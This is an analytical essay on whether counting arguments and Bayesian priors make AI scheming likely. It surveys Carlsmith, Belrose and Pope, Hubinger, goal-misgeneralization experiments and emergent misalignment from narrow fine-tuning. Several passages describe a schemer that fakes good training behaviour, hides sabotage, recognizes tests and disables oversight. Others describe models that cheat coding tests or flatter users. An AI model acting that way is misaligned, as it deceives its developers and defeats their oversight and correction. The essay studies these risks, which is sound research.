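Although individual goals are tied, we might still be able to say something about whole classes of them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a developer who rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training scores its behaviour. Several kinds of model would do well. One wants gold coins in the episode, as the developer intended. Others want something closely related to gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as the most paperclips possible over all time, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

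The first three kinds need fairly specific goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain power. The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, is that there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this argument, because it treats SGD as equally likely to pick any individual model that does well. He compares it to predicting which restaurant Bob chose by counting the restaurants in town. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the count is a poor guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

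Carlsmith also points out how quickly training could overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent cuts the set of remaining goals at least in half. Then 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. This argument works only if the steps favour non-schemers. If both kinds of model do equally well at every step, the odds stay at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 however long training lasts.

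Carlsmith gives a reason why they might not do equally well. A schemer has to work out that good training performance serves its goal and keep checking whether the moment has come to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it must hide that. This effort could reduce its reward. If the effort raised a schemer's loss by 0.001 nats per example, about 69,300 examples would cancel odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favor. Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage schemers get from simpler goals, but he is unsure how large it is. A capable schemer could avoid most of it by behaving well and waiting for an obvious opportunity.

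### The argument as a Bayes factor

The following invented numbers illustrate the counting argument. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 long-term goals would lead a model to do well in training by scheming, while only one of 1,000 other goals would lead to good training behaviour. If the goals within each class are equally probable, the training data have a probability of 0.9 under the first class and 0.001 under the second, which gives a Bayes factor of 900 in favour of schemers. Starting from even odds between the classes, the probability of a schemer rises to 99.9%.

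Even prior odds don't account for the machinery that scheming requires. If a network needs 10 more bits of its weights to have particular values to scheme, only one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 random draws of the weights will contain that machinery. The prior odds are then 1 to 1,024, the posterior odds are 900/1,024, or 0.88, and the probability of a schemer is 47%. If the machinery requires 5 bits, the probability is 97%, and if it requires 20 bits, the probability is below 0.1%.

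The Bayes factor of 900 also depends on which goals we assign to each class. The table changes only those assignments and holds each goal's prior probability fixed, including the 10-bit penalty.

| Classes compared | Prior odds, schemers to others | Bayes factor | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 long-term goals and 1,000 others | 1 to 1,024 | 900 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 long-term goals and 100 others, including the one that fits | 1 to 102.4 | 90 | 0.88 |
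| The 900 long-term goals that fit and the one other goal that fits | 900 to 1,024 | 1 | 0.88 |

Removing 900 unsuitable goals from the second class cuts its prior probability by a factor of ten but makes its members ten times more likely to fit on average, so the two changes cancel. Only the product of the Bayes factor and the prior odds matters, and it depends on the joint prior. This is the probability of each goal together with the machinery that would turn it into good training behaviour.

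Assigning even odds to classes gives an answer that depends on how the classes are drawn. The first division gives 99.9%, the second 98.9% and the third 50%. So a count of goals can't establish that schemers are likely without a reason to think the counted goals are about equally probable, once the machinery is included.

### The same argument about memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument because an argument of the same form leads to the false conclusion that we should expect SGD to produce networks that memorize their training data instead of generalizing. The reasoning is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while one that memorizes can do almost anything on other inputs, so more networks memorize than generalize.

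Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10 to the power of 430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 of them give the right answer to all 992 problems in the training set. A learner that picked one of these at random would get about one new problem in 19,999 right. Networks trained on the 992 problems do generalize, so SGD is far from picking at random among the functions that fit.

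Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy no better than chance, and their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% test accuracy.

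Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives possible outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives contradictory answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes, as with the redrawn classes in the table. They write that it seems to work for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would predict that dice usually end up balanced on an edge or a corner.

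Their example refutes the assumption that every function that fits is equally probable, which the random-network experiments had already shown to be false. But it doesn't follow that schemers are improbable. A network that memorizes fails on held-out data, so anyone can check whether training has produced one. A schemer and a well-meaning model both pass that test, so the success of deep learning is equally probable whichever one training produces.

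Carlsmith made a similar reply. If Bob went golfing last week although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. This is correct but incomplete, because when a method has failed on a question we can check, it is also fair to trust it less on one we can't.

Carlsmith's own version, which he calls the hazy counting argument, is weaker than the strict one. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still do well in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal" but says that it is the one that moves him. In his view, scheming is a serious candidate because many different goals could lead to it, whereas only one peculiar goal would lead a model to do well in training so that the lab's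 staff get pay rises.

Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for memorization is just as easy to write. Carlsmith accepts this and thinks that someone who knew nothing about trained networks would have been right to take memorization seriously. He is defending a prior, and he agrees that good evidence about SGD's preferences would soon outweigh it. On this reading the hazy argument is reasonable, but it doesn't imply a particular probability. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if training produces a coherently goal-directed model that understands its situation. Belrose and Pope suggest perhaps 0.1% or less for future systems. The odds differ by a factor of about 330, equivalent to a difference of about 8 bits in the prior.

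### What should be counted

Hubinger replied, in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's post, that they had counted the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions predicts memorization, but said that a proper argument counts algorithms or parameter settings. His example was a set of points on a straight line. Many different programs draw that line, since anyone can take a short program and add comments or other text that the computer ignores. The line therefore counts many times when we count programs, even though it is only one function and countless other functions memorize the points and do something else in between.

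Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we choose a string of 1,000 bits at random and run it as a program. A program that draws the line needs 100 bits and ignores the rest, so at least 2⁹⁰⁰ strings draw the line. A program that stores the points in a table needs 600 bits, which leaves 400 to specify its behaviour everywhere else, so at most 2⁴⁰⁰ strings memorize the points. The random string is therefore at least 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to draw the line as to memorize the points, even though the line is a single function and the memorizing programs compute a huge number of different ones. The theorem about small teacher networks inside large ones relies on the same effect, since most of the large network's weights can take any value.

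Belrose rejected Hubinger's use of programs of varying length, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed structure and size. Belrose pointed instead to the neural network Gaussian process, which Valle Pérez and colleagues used to approximate the prior over functions. Hubinger answered that this was the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. He also said that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to do the count. Belrose replied that Hubinger should then produce the calculation, since the claim that more weight settings correspond to scheming is empirical and could easily be false.

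Hubinger had said in his original talk that there is essentially only one way to build a model that internally shares its designers' goals exactly. Critics pointed out that this can't be true of weight settings, because swapping neurons alone gives a huge number of equivalent weight settings for any network. Hubinger replied that the talk was high-level and that he had always meant parameters or algorithms. The two sides ended up nearly agreeing that what matters is the share of weight space that schemers occupy among networks that fit the training data. Nobody knows that share, and they disagreed about what to believe in the meantime. Hubinger thinks simplified priors over programs or circuits are informative enough to make scheming a real concern, while Belrose thinks they have no bearing on neural networks.

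### How many bits a goal costs

If each algorithm is weighted by its number of copies, a shorter one outweighs a longer one by a factor of two for each bit of difference. The counting argument then largely becomes an argument about simplicity. In its usual form, a schemer can have any long-term goal, so training with SGD can produce one with a very simple goal, while a well-meaning model needs a specific and perhaps complicated goal. Carlsmith describes an analysis by Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a model's knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

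This argument works only if "simple" has a definite meaning. Carlsmith warns against what he calls trivial simplicity, in which a hypothesis is simple just because it has a high prior probability. Belrose and Pope make the same objection. If "simple" means "probable", a goal's simplicity can't be evidence that it is probable.

Carlsmith prefers to ask how many parameters a goal takes up. He estimates that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most about a million of them to represent a concept such as honesty. A schemer doesn't save that many, because it needs to understand honesty to fake it. It can save only on the link that turns a concept the model already has into its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50-bit labels can distinguish them all, so the simplest schemer-like goal saves at most about 50 bits over a goal of average length. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth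 of the model, and Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

Whether a small difference in simplicity matters depends on why SGD favours simple goals. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. SGD may favour them because they free up parameters that can be used to get more reward, in which case saving 50 parameters out of a trillion is negligible. Or it may favour simplicity in addition to reward, as the Bayesian account implies. A goal that is 50 bits simpler then has prior odds higher by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, regardless of the size of the rest of the model.

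The same figure also limits the counting argument. Suppose a random choice among the 2⁵⁰ concepts fills the goal slot. Nearly all of them might motivate scheming, while the single intended goal has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Schemers then have an advantage of at most 50 bits, which would disappear if scheming needed 50 bits of extra machinery. Finzi and colleagues stored weights at 3 bits each, so 17 weights could hold that much. A difference of 35 nats in training loss, summed over the whole run, would also cancel the advantage. It is hard to be confident about effects this small, and the calculation assumes that a network has a separate goal slot.

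Carlsmith raises two further doubts. First, if SGD selected only for the simplest long-term goal, we should expect schemers with goals unrelated to training, such as filling the universe with hydrogen, which he finds implausible. If goals that were prominent in training are easier to adopt, that should also favor the goal the developers rewarded. Second, the usual explanation for SGD's preference for simplicity is that real patterns tend to be simple, so the preference helps a network predict. This explanation doesn't carry over to goals, because there is no true goal for the network to find. So even if the premise about data behind the prior-mass claim holds, the question of goals remains open.

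### Behaviours and goals

Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is a set of goals to count. They accept goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and that a goal is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They contrast this with what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside the model that causes its behaviour. They note that developers generally get better results by training a network as a whole than by assembling it from separate parts, such as a goal and a planner.

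Belrose and Pope give the example of a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system contains an explicit objective, but its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier to a Bayesian update on the language model's prior over plans. With a very large N, they expect the system to find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's management.

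Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and can see that the flight will get them there. If AI systems plan this way, it makes sense to ask what they are planning for. Belrose and Pope said that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

The equal-likelihood argument holds on either view. For a goal reductionist, two networks with different goals are two functions whose outputs match in training and differ somewhere else, so the data still can't distinguish them. But goal reductionism undermines the count, because a prior that looks natural over behaviours may look very strange when translated into a prior over goals. A participant in an earlier forum debate about deception made this point, and added that developers keep changing their designs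 until smaller models behave well, so a large model's prior is partly a product of that process.

The relevant prior is also not the distribution of random weights. Developers train a language model on text first and then adjust it with rewards, so the model that comes out of the first stage serves as the prior for the second. Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, is a form of Bayesian inference if it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under such a penalty is

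q(τ) ∝ p(τ) × e^(R(τ)/β)

where p(τ) is the probability that the starting model gives to an output τ, R(τ) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with the same reward keep the odds they had before. What people have written therefore shapes the result, and this could favour either side. Few authors want to fill the universe with hydrogen, but plenty of people, from job applicants to politicians, misrepresent their motives to get ahead.

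Belrose and Pope draw a more reassuring conclusion from goal reductionism. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems have the right goals in every sense that matters. This assumes that training covers those situations. A commenter objected that evolution selected people for having children, yet fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. Contraception, careers and cities had changed the situations people faced, even though their genes hadn't changed.

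### Selection by behaviour

Some newer work starts from the selection process instead of from a prior over goals. *You Are What You Eat* traces a network's behaviour back to patterns in the data. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an approach based on identifying which patterns of thought in a model cause their own survival through training. The post names three types. Fitness-seekers want to survive training or want something close to that, such as reward. Schemers want to survive training as a means to long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering users or writing code that only passes the tests.

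All three behave the same way in training, doing whatever is rewarded most. According to the post, motives matter because the three behave differently in deployment. A schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance. A kludge that cheats on coding tests probably wouldn't, since its aims fit only the situations it met in training. In Bayesian terms, selection supplies the likelihood, which is the same for all three. The model is useful for listing what could survive training, but judging which of the three is likely also requires a prior.

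The post also concedes that selection may not be the main cause of an AI system's motives. Reflection could change them, and so could cultural exchange between many copies of a system during deployment, much as culture shapes much of what people want. If that happens, even a correct posterior at the end of training would describe only the motives the system had before those changes.

Carlsmith discusses two arguments for scheming that depend on the path training takes, which the Bayesian calculation also leaves out. A model might acquire a long-term goal by accident before it understands that it is in training, and begin to scheme once it does. Or, when it comes to understand this, the smallest change to its weights that improves its reward might be one that makes it a schemer. Before then, training penalizes any long-term goal that lowers its reward. A Bayesian learner's posterior does not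 depend on the order of the data, so it could not represent any of these effects.

### What a prior over goals would require

To calculate the probability of a schemer from the Bayesian account, researchers would need the total prior mass of the weights that fit the training data and produce a schemer, and the total for all other weights that fit. They would need both totals for the actual architecture, with the weights after training on text as the starting point. They would also need evidence that later training produces the two kinds of network roughly in proportion to these totals.

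No current method is nearly precise enough. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of the region around the small language model Pythia 31M at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, and a Bayes factor of 900 changes that exponent by only about 3. Errors might cancel between two similar networks, since most of the weights would have the same function in both. But the estimate covers only one region, and the total for each class also depends on the number of such regions.

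Recognizing a schemer would be just as hard. A Gaussian process gives the probability of each set of outputs on a list of inputs, but nobody has a list of the inputs on which a schemer would reveal itself. Looking at the weights might help, but Watanabe writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024) that checking a singular model's parameters can't tell us whether learning has followed the designer's intention, because the parameters' role is not unique. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since two settings of the weights that compute the same function differ in ways that don't matter, and researchers can often work out what part of a network does. But no method yet identifies a network's goals reliably enough to sort all the networks that fit.

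Observed behaviour can also break the tie, without any knowledge of the prior, if the two hypotheses don't predict it equally. Suppose a schemer recognizes 90% of tests as tests and gives itself away on a tenth of the others. It then passes each test with probability 0.99, and 500 independent tests in a row with probability of about 0.0066. If a well-meaning model always passes, then passing all 500 favours the well-meaning hypothesis by a factor of about 150. If the schemer recognizes every test of that kind, the results are equally probable under both hypotheses and the odds don't change.

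## Experiments on behaviour that the training data leave open

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the training data do not change the odds between them. The goals lead to different behaviour only on inputs that training did not cover. To learn about goals, experimenters therefore have to build training data that leave some behaviour open and then observe what the trained network does. Researchers have done this with images, video games and language models. Their results are also evidence about whether a trained network behaves like a sample from the posterior on inputs that training did not cover. Arguments that infer goals from prior mass assume that it does.

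### A near-exact posterior on altered images

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared Bayesian averages of networks with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. When the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, ordinary training with weight decay approximately finds this setting. Most Bayesian methods for networks approximate the posterior only roughly. Izmailov and colleagues instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the posterior closely but takes hours on eight processors even for a small network.

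On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, the Bayesian average of a 20-layer residual network was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, which people can still recognize, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and the MAP solution 69%. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST digits. Its last column gives results for variational Bayes with independent weights, a much cruder approximation to the posterior.

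| Test images | MAP solution | Bayesian average, near-exact | Bayesian average, variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

On every altered set in the table, the cruder approximation did at least as well as the near-exact one, so the failures come from the posterior itself, not from errors in sampling it.

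### Weights that the data never constrain

In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel only ever multiplies zero in training, so it doesn't affect how well the network fits the data. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the prior on this weight is independent of the other weights, its posterior is identical to its prior. Networks sampled from the posterior therefore have random values for this weight. The MAP solution sets it to zero, where the prior density is highest. When noise makes the border pixels nonzero, the random weights affect the Bayesian average's predictions, while the MAP solution still ignores those pixels.

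In a model with two inputs, the training data can leave one weight undetermined. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with an independent standard normal prior on each weight. In all 100 training examples x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the labels average 1, and the noise has variance 1. The posterior for w₁ has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.1, while the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior. The MAP solution is w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.

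For a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the MAP solution predicts 0.99. Draws from the posterior also predict 0.99 on average, but with a standard deviation of 3. In a linear model, Bayesian averaging keeps the right mean and only adds uncertainty. Passing the sum through a ReLU hardly changes the fit to the training data, but it raises the mean prediction here because the ReLU sets negative draws to zero and keeps positive ones. The average prediction rises to 1.76, and to about 12.5 at x₂ = 30, while the MAP prediction stays at 0.99.

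The training data are equally probable whether the true w₂ is 0 or 1, but which learner is better depends on its value. If w₂ is 0, x₂ has no effect on the label, and the linear model's Bayesian average has an expected loss 0.7 nats higher than the MAP solution at x₂ = 3. If w₂ is 1, the correct answer at that point is 4, and the MAP solution has an expected loss of 5.9 nats, against 2.6 for the Bayesian average.

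Izmailov and colleagues extended the result from black pixels to any linear combination of inputs that is constant throughout the training data. In their MNIST networks, the posterior along such directions matched the prior almost exactly. The Bayesian average did much worse when noise was added along the 50 directions in which the images vary least, while the MAP solution was barely affected. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally. They then designed a prior that is narrow in the directions where the training images hardly vary. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, this prior raised the Bayesian average's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%.

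Without weight decay, training leaves an unconstrained weight at its starting value, because the weight's gradient is always zero. Networks usually start with small weights, so in these experiments those trained without weight decay were about as robust as those trained with it. Larger starting weights made the networks less robust to most alterations. So on inputs that training did not cover, an ordinary network's starting weights determine its behaviour as the prior does in Bayesian inference, but the resulting behaviour can differ.

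On unaltered digits, the MAP solution and the Bayesian average differ by 0.3 percentage points, but on noisy digits they differ by 27 points. This is a serious problem for inferring goals from prior mass. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler on inputs like those in training. That does not guarantee that the two agree on inputs where rival goals would lead to different behaviour.

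Noise is still a poor model of a rival goal, because a network that misreads a noisy digit is failing at its task, not pursuing a different one. Another experiment by Izmailov and colleagues comes closer. They altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels encoded the correct class, then removed the code at test time. A network could fit the training data by reading either the digit or the code. With a convolutional network, the MAP solution classified only 48.6% of the test images correctly, against 64.3% for the Bayesian average and 73.0% for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The Bayesian average was also ahead with a fully connected network, by 90.8% to 88.7%. Averaging presumably helped because some networks relied less on the code than others. So Bayesian averaging is not always worse under distribution shift, and its effect depends on what the training data left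 open.

### The coin at the end of the level

A classifier that reads a code instead of a digit has no goal in any interesting sense, but an agent that moves through an environment is easier to describe in terms of goals because we can see where it goes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training.

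The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right next to a wall. Getting the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward in training. At test time they put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

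An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often, but this need not mean that the coin attracted it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that did 3.63% better than its baseline, and suggests that the agent may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

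When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often at test time, and adding more of these levels raised the rate further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

The Bayesian account explains why so few levels might be enough. Suppose that "go right" starts with a prior advantage of 50 bits over "get the coin", that each level multiplies a policy's probability by e raised to the reward it earned (with the coin worth 1), and that "go right" misses half of the randomly placed coins. If 2% of levels are randomized, "go right" earns an average of 0.01 less reward per level than "get the coin", so it loses its advantage after about 3,470 levels. But any learner that responds to reward would also shift toward "get the coin", so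 the result doesn't favour the Bayesian account over other explanations.

Varying the training data helped less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always found the cheese. Perhaps heading for the corner first and then searching nearby loses too little reward for training to remove the habit.

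Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape when both had marked the goal in training. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked its path. This fits Evan Hubinger's remark that image classifiers sort by colour when colour and shape agree in training.

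These experiments show that when several behaviours fit the training data equally well, training can consistently favour one that its designers didn't intend. They don't show that prior mass is the reason. Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why a substitute goal could be easier to learn than the intended one. Its features may be simpler, for which they cite Valle Pérez and colleagues on random networks, or it may be achieved more often during training. In a game where agents collected keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward, agents trained with few keys went on to collect far more than they could use. Agents reach keys before they can open any chest, so pursuing keys gives them an earlier signal of progress. This effect depends on the path of training, so prior mass, which only counts weight settings, doesn't capture it.

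The agents also had no single goal that a prior could assign a probability to. In CoinRun, the actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go right, while the critic, which estimated future reward, had learned to value reaching the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic valued most.

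### Inferring a goal from a path

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which compares two marginal likelihoods. One is the probability of a path τ averaged over a prior on reward functions R, and the other is its probability averaged over a prior on devices d, which are fixed rules that map what the agent sees to an action:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d)

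They tried the test on a grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. For a policy that walked efficiently to where the goal had been in training, −ln p was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, a Bayes factor of about 8 million in favour of an agent, although one with the wrong goal. For a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random elsewhere, −ln p was 72 under the agent hypothesis and 69 under the device hypothesis, a Bayes factor of about 20 in favour of a device.

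Here the marginal likelihood does give evidence about goals, because the experimenters wrote down the priors and could add up every term. They concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums soon become impossible to compute in larger settings. The method also needs the path the agent takes after the goal has moved, so it can identify a goal only after the agent's behaviour has revealed it.

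### Narrow bad advice, broad misalignment

A similar tie arises when developers fine-tune a finished language model by training it further on a small set of examples. Betley and others found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before the result was published showed it was highly unexpected.

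Turner and colleagues built cleaner examples by fine-tuning models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical answers or risky financial tips. A model could fit the medical examples by becoming harmful only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general, and the models became harmful in general. A very small change to the weights is enough to cause this. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, studies a version of a 14-billion-parameter model with rank-one adapters on just nine layers. A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two vectors.

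Bayesian updating could explain the breadth of the effect. A model learns from text to imitate many characters. Suppose that, of those who would give bad medical advice, 90% are careless or malicious about everything and 10% only about medicine. The fine-tuning examples are equally probable under both types, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of the first type. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual shares.

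Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, consider another explanation, that fine-tuning may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted answer or the most downvoted one. Both sets produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. If good answers also make a model worse, part of the effect is probably a loss of earlier training and not a choice between a narrow goal and a general one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the broad generalization contested, and pairs each harmful data set with a harmless control to separate the two effects. It also notes that misalignment scores for identical answers shift substantially with the choice of judge or threshold.

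### Efficiency, stability and prior mass

In 2026, Soligo and others compared the narrow and general solutions. According to a summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, they found that the general solution is much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is usually called more efficient if it achieves the same training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if disturbing those weights raises the loss less. Both properties are related to prior mass.

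Under a Gaussian prior centred on the weights before fine-tuning, with standard deviation σ for each weight, the prior mass of the region around a solution is roughly the prior density there times the region's volume. Efficiency affects the density. If the general solution is a distance of 1 from the starting weights and the narrow one a distance of 1.5, the general solution's log density is higher by (1.5² − 1²)/2σ². That is 62.5 nats if σ is 0.1 and 0.6 nats if σ is 1. The general solution has the higher density for any σ, but the size of its advantage depends on σ, which fine-tuning does not specify.

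Stability affects the volume, but a more stable solution can have a smaller volume. Suppose the loss has curvatures of 100 and 0.01 in two directions around one solution, and 10 in both directions around a second. Random disturbances raise the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures, which is about 100 for the first solution and 20 for the second, so the second is more stable. The volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the curvatures, which is 1 for the first solution and 100 for the second, so the first has ten times the volume. A network has millions of directions, and Scherlis and Belrose found that the least constrained ones can dominate its volume.

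Efficiency also affects training in a way unrelated to prior mass. Gradient descent moves first in the directions that reduce the loss fastest, so it tends to reach a solution early if that solution needs only a small change, and it may stop there. Soligo's comparison therefore explains why training favours the general solution, but not whether this is due to the prior or to the path gradient descent takes. Efficiency and stability are reasonable clues to prior mass, but they can't replace it in a calculation. They also explain the outcome only after the fact, because someone has to train both solutions before comparing them.

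Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for alternatives by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would reach equally low training loss with less general harm. They measured the largest gap in alignment scores between two runs where the one with higher loss was also less aligned. The gap shrank steadily as they asked more test questions, so it seems to have been mostly sampling noise. This agrees with the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach by ordinary training, but the runs may all have ended at the same solution.

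### Predictions made before the test

To test the Bayesian account, researchers would measure the prior and use it to predict which of two goals that fit the training data equally well will emerge, before training the network to check. No published experiment seems to have done all of this yet, though several studies from 2026 do part of it.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, come closest on the theoretical side. They extend Watanabe's formula to learning from reward by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The trade-off is the same one that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described for shortcuts, except that n is now the number of episodes. A simple policy stays more probable than a complex one with lower regret until n/ln n exceeds the difference in λ divided by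 the difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues predicted that training would pass through simple policies before complex ones, and that λ would jump whenever regret dropped. They tested this with a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than chance. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimated λ rose at each change, as predicted.

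The middle policy resembles the corner-seeking habit in Langosco's mazes, and the formula suggests when it should persist. Suppose its λ is 20 lower than the direct policy's, and it earns 0.3 less than the direct policy whenever the cheese is away from the corner. If the cheese is away from the corner in a third of episodes, the direct policy becomes more probable after about 1,460 episodes. At 1% of episodes, the switch takes about 74,800 episodes, and if the cheese is always in the corner, it never occurs.

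However, Elliott and colleagues predicted the order of the stages, not which policy would appear, and they estimated λ from weights that training had already reached. They describe the relation between their posterior and actual training as an open problem. λ also kept falling slowly after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The same policy can therefore lie in regions of very different size, so λ at one point does not give the prior mass of a policy, let alone of a goal.

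Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, do make numerical predictions. They fine-tuned five language models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, with many different training settings. They then measured how often each model gave such answers there and in other domains, such as do-it-yourself repairs. After a transformation called the probit, which converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

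probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training domain)

Models of different sizes and families fell on roughly the same line for each pair of domains. With an invented slope β of 0.6 and intercept α of −0.6, rates of 10%, 50% and 90% in the training domain correspond to about 9%, 27% and 57% in the other domain. The simplest form of the Bayesian explanation does not produce a line like this, because if the fine-tuned models were a fixed 9-to-1 mixture of generally and narrowly harmful characters, the rate in the other domain would always be 90% of the rate in the training domain.

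To test the prediction, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one of the models and then predicted that model's rates. The median share of the variation explained (R²) was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. This is a real forecast, but it is based on the behaviour of other fine-tuned models, not on a measured prior. Fitting the line also requires examples from the new domain, and nobody has a sample of genuine opportunities to seize power.

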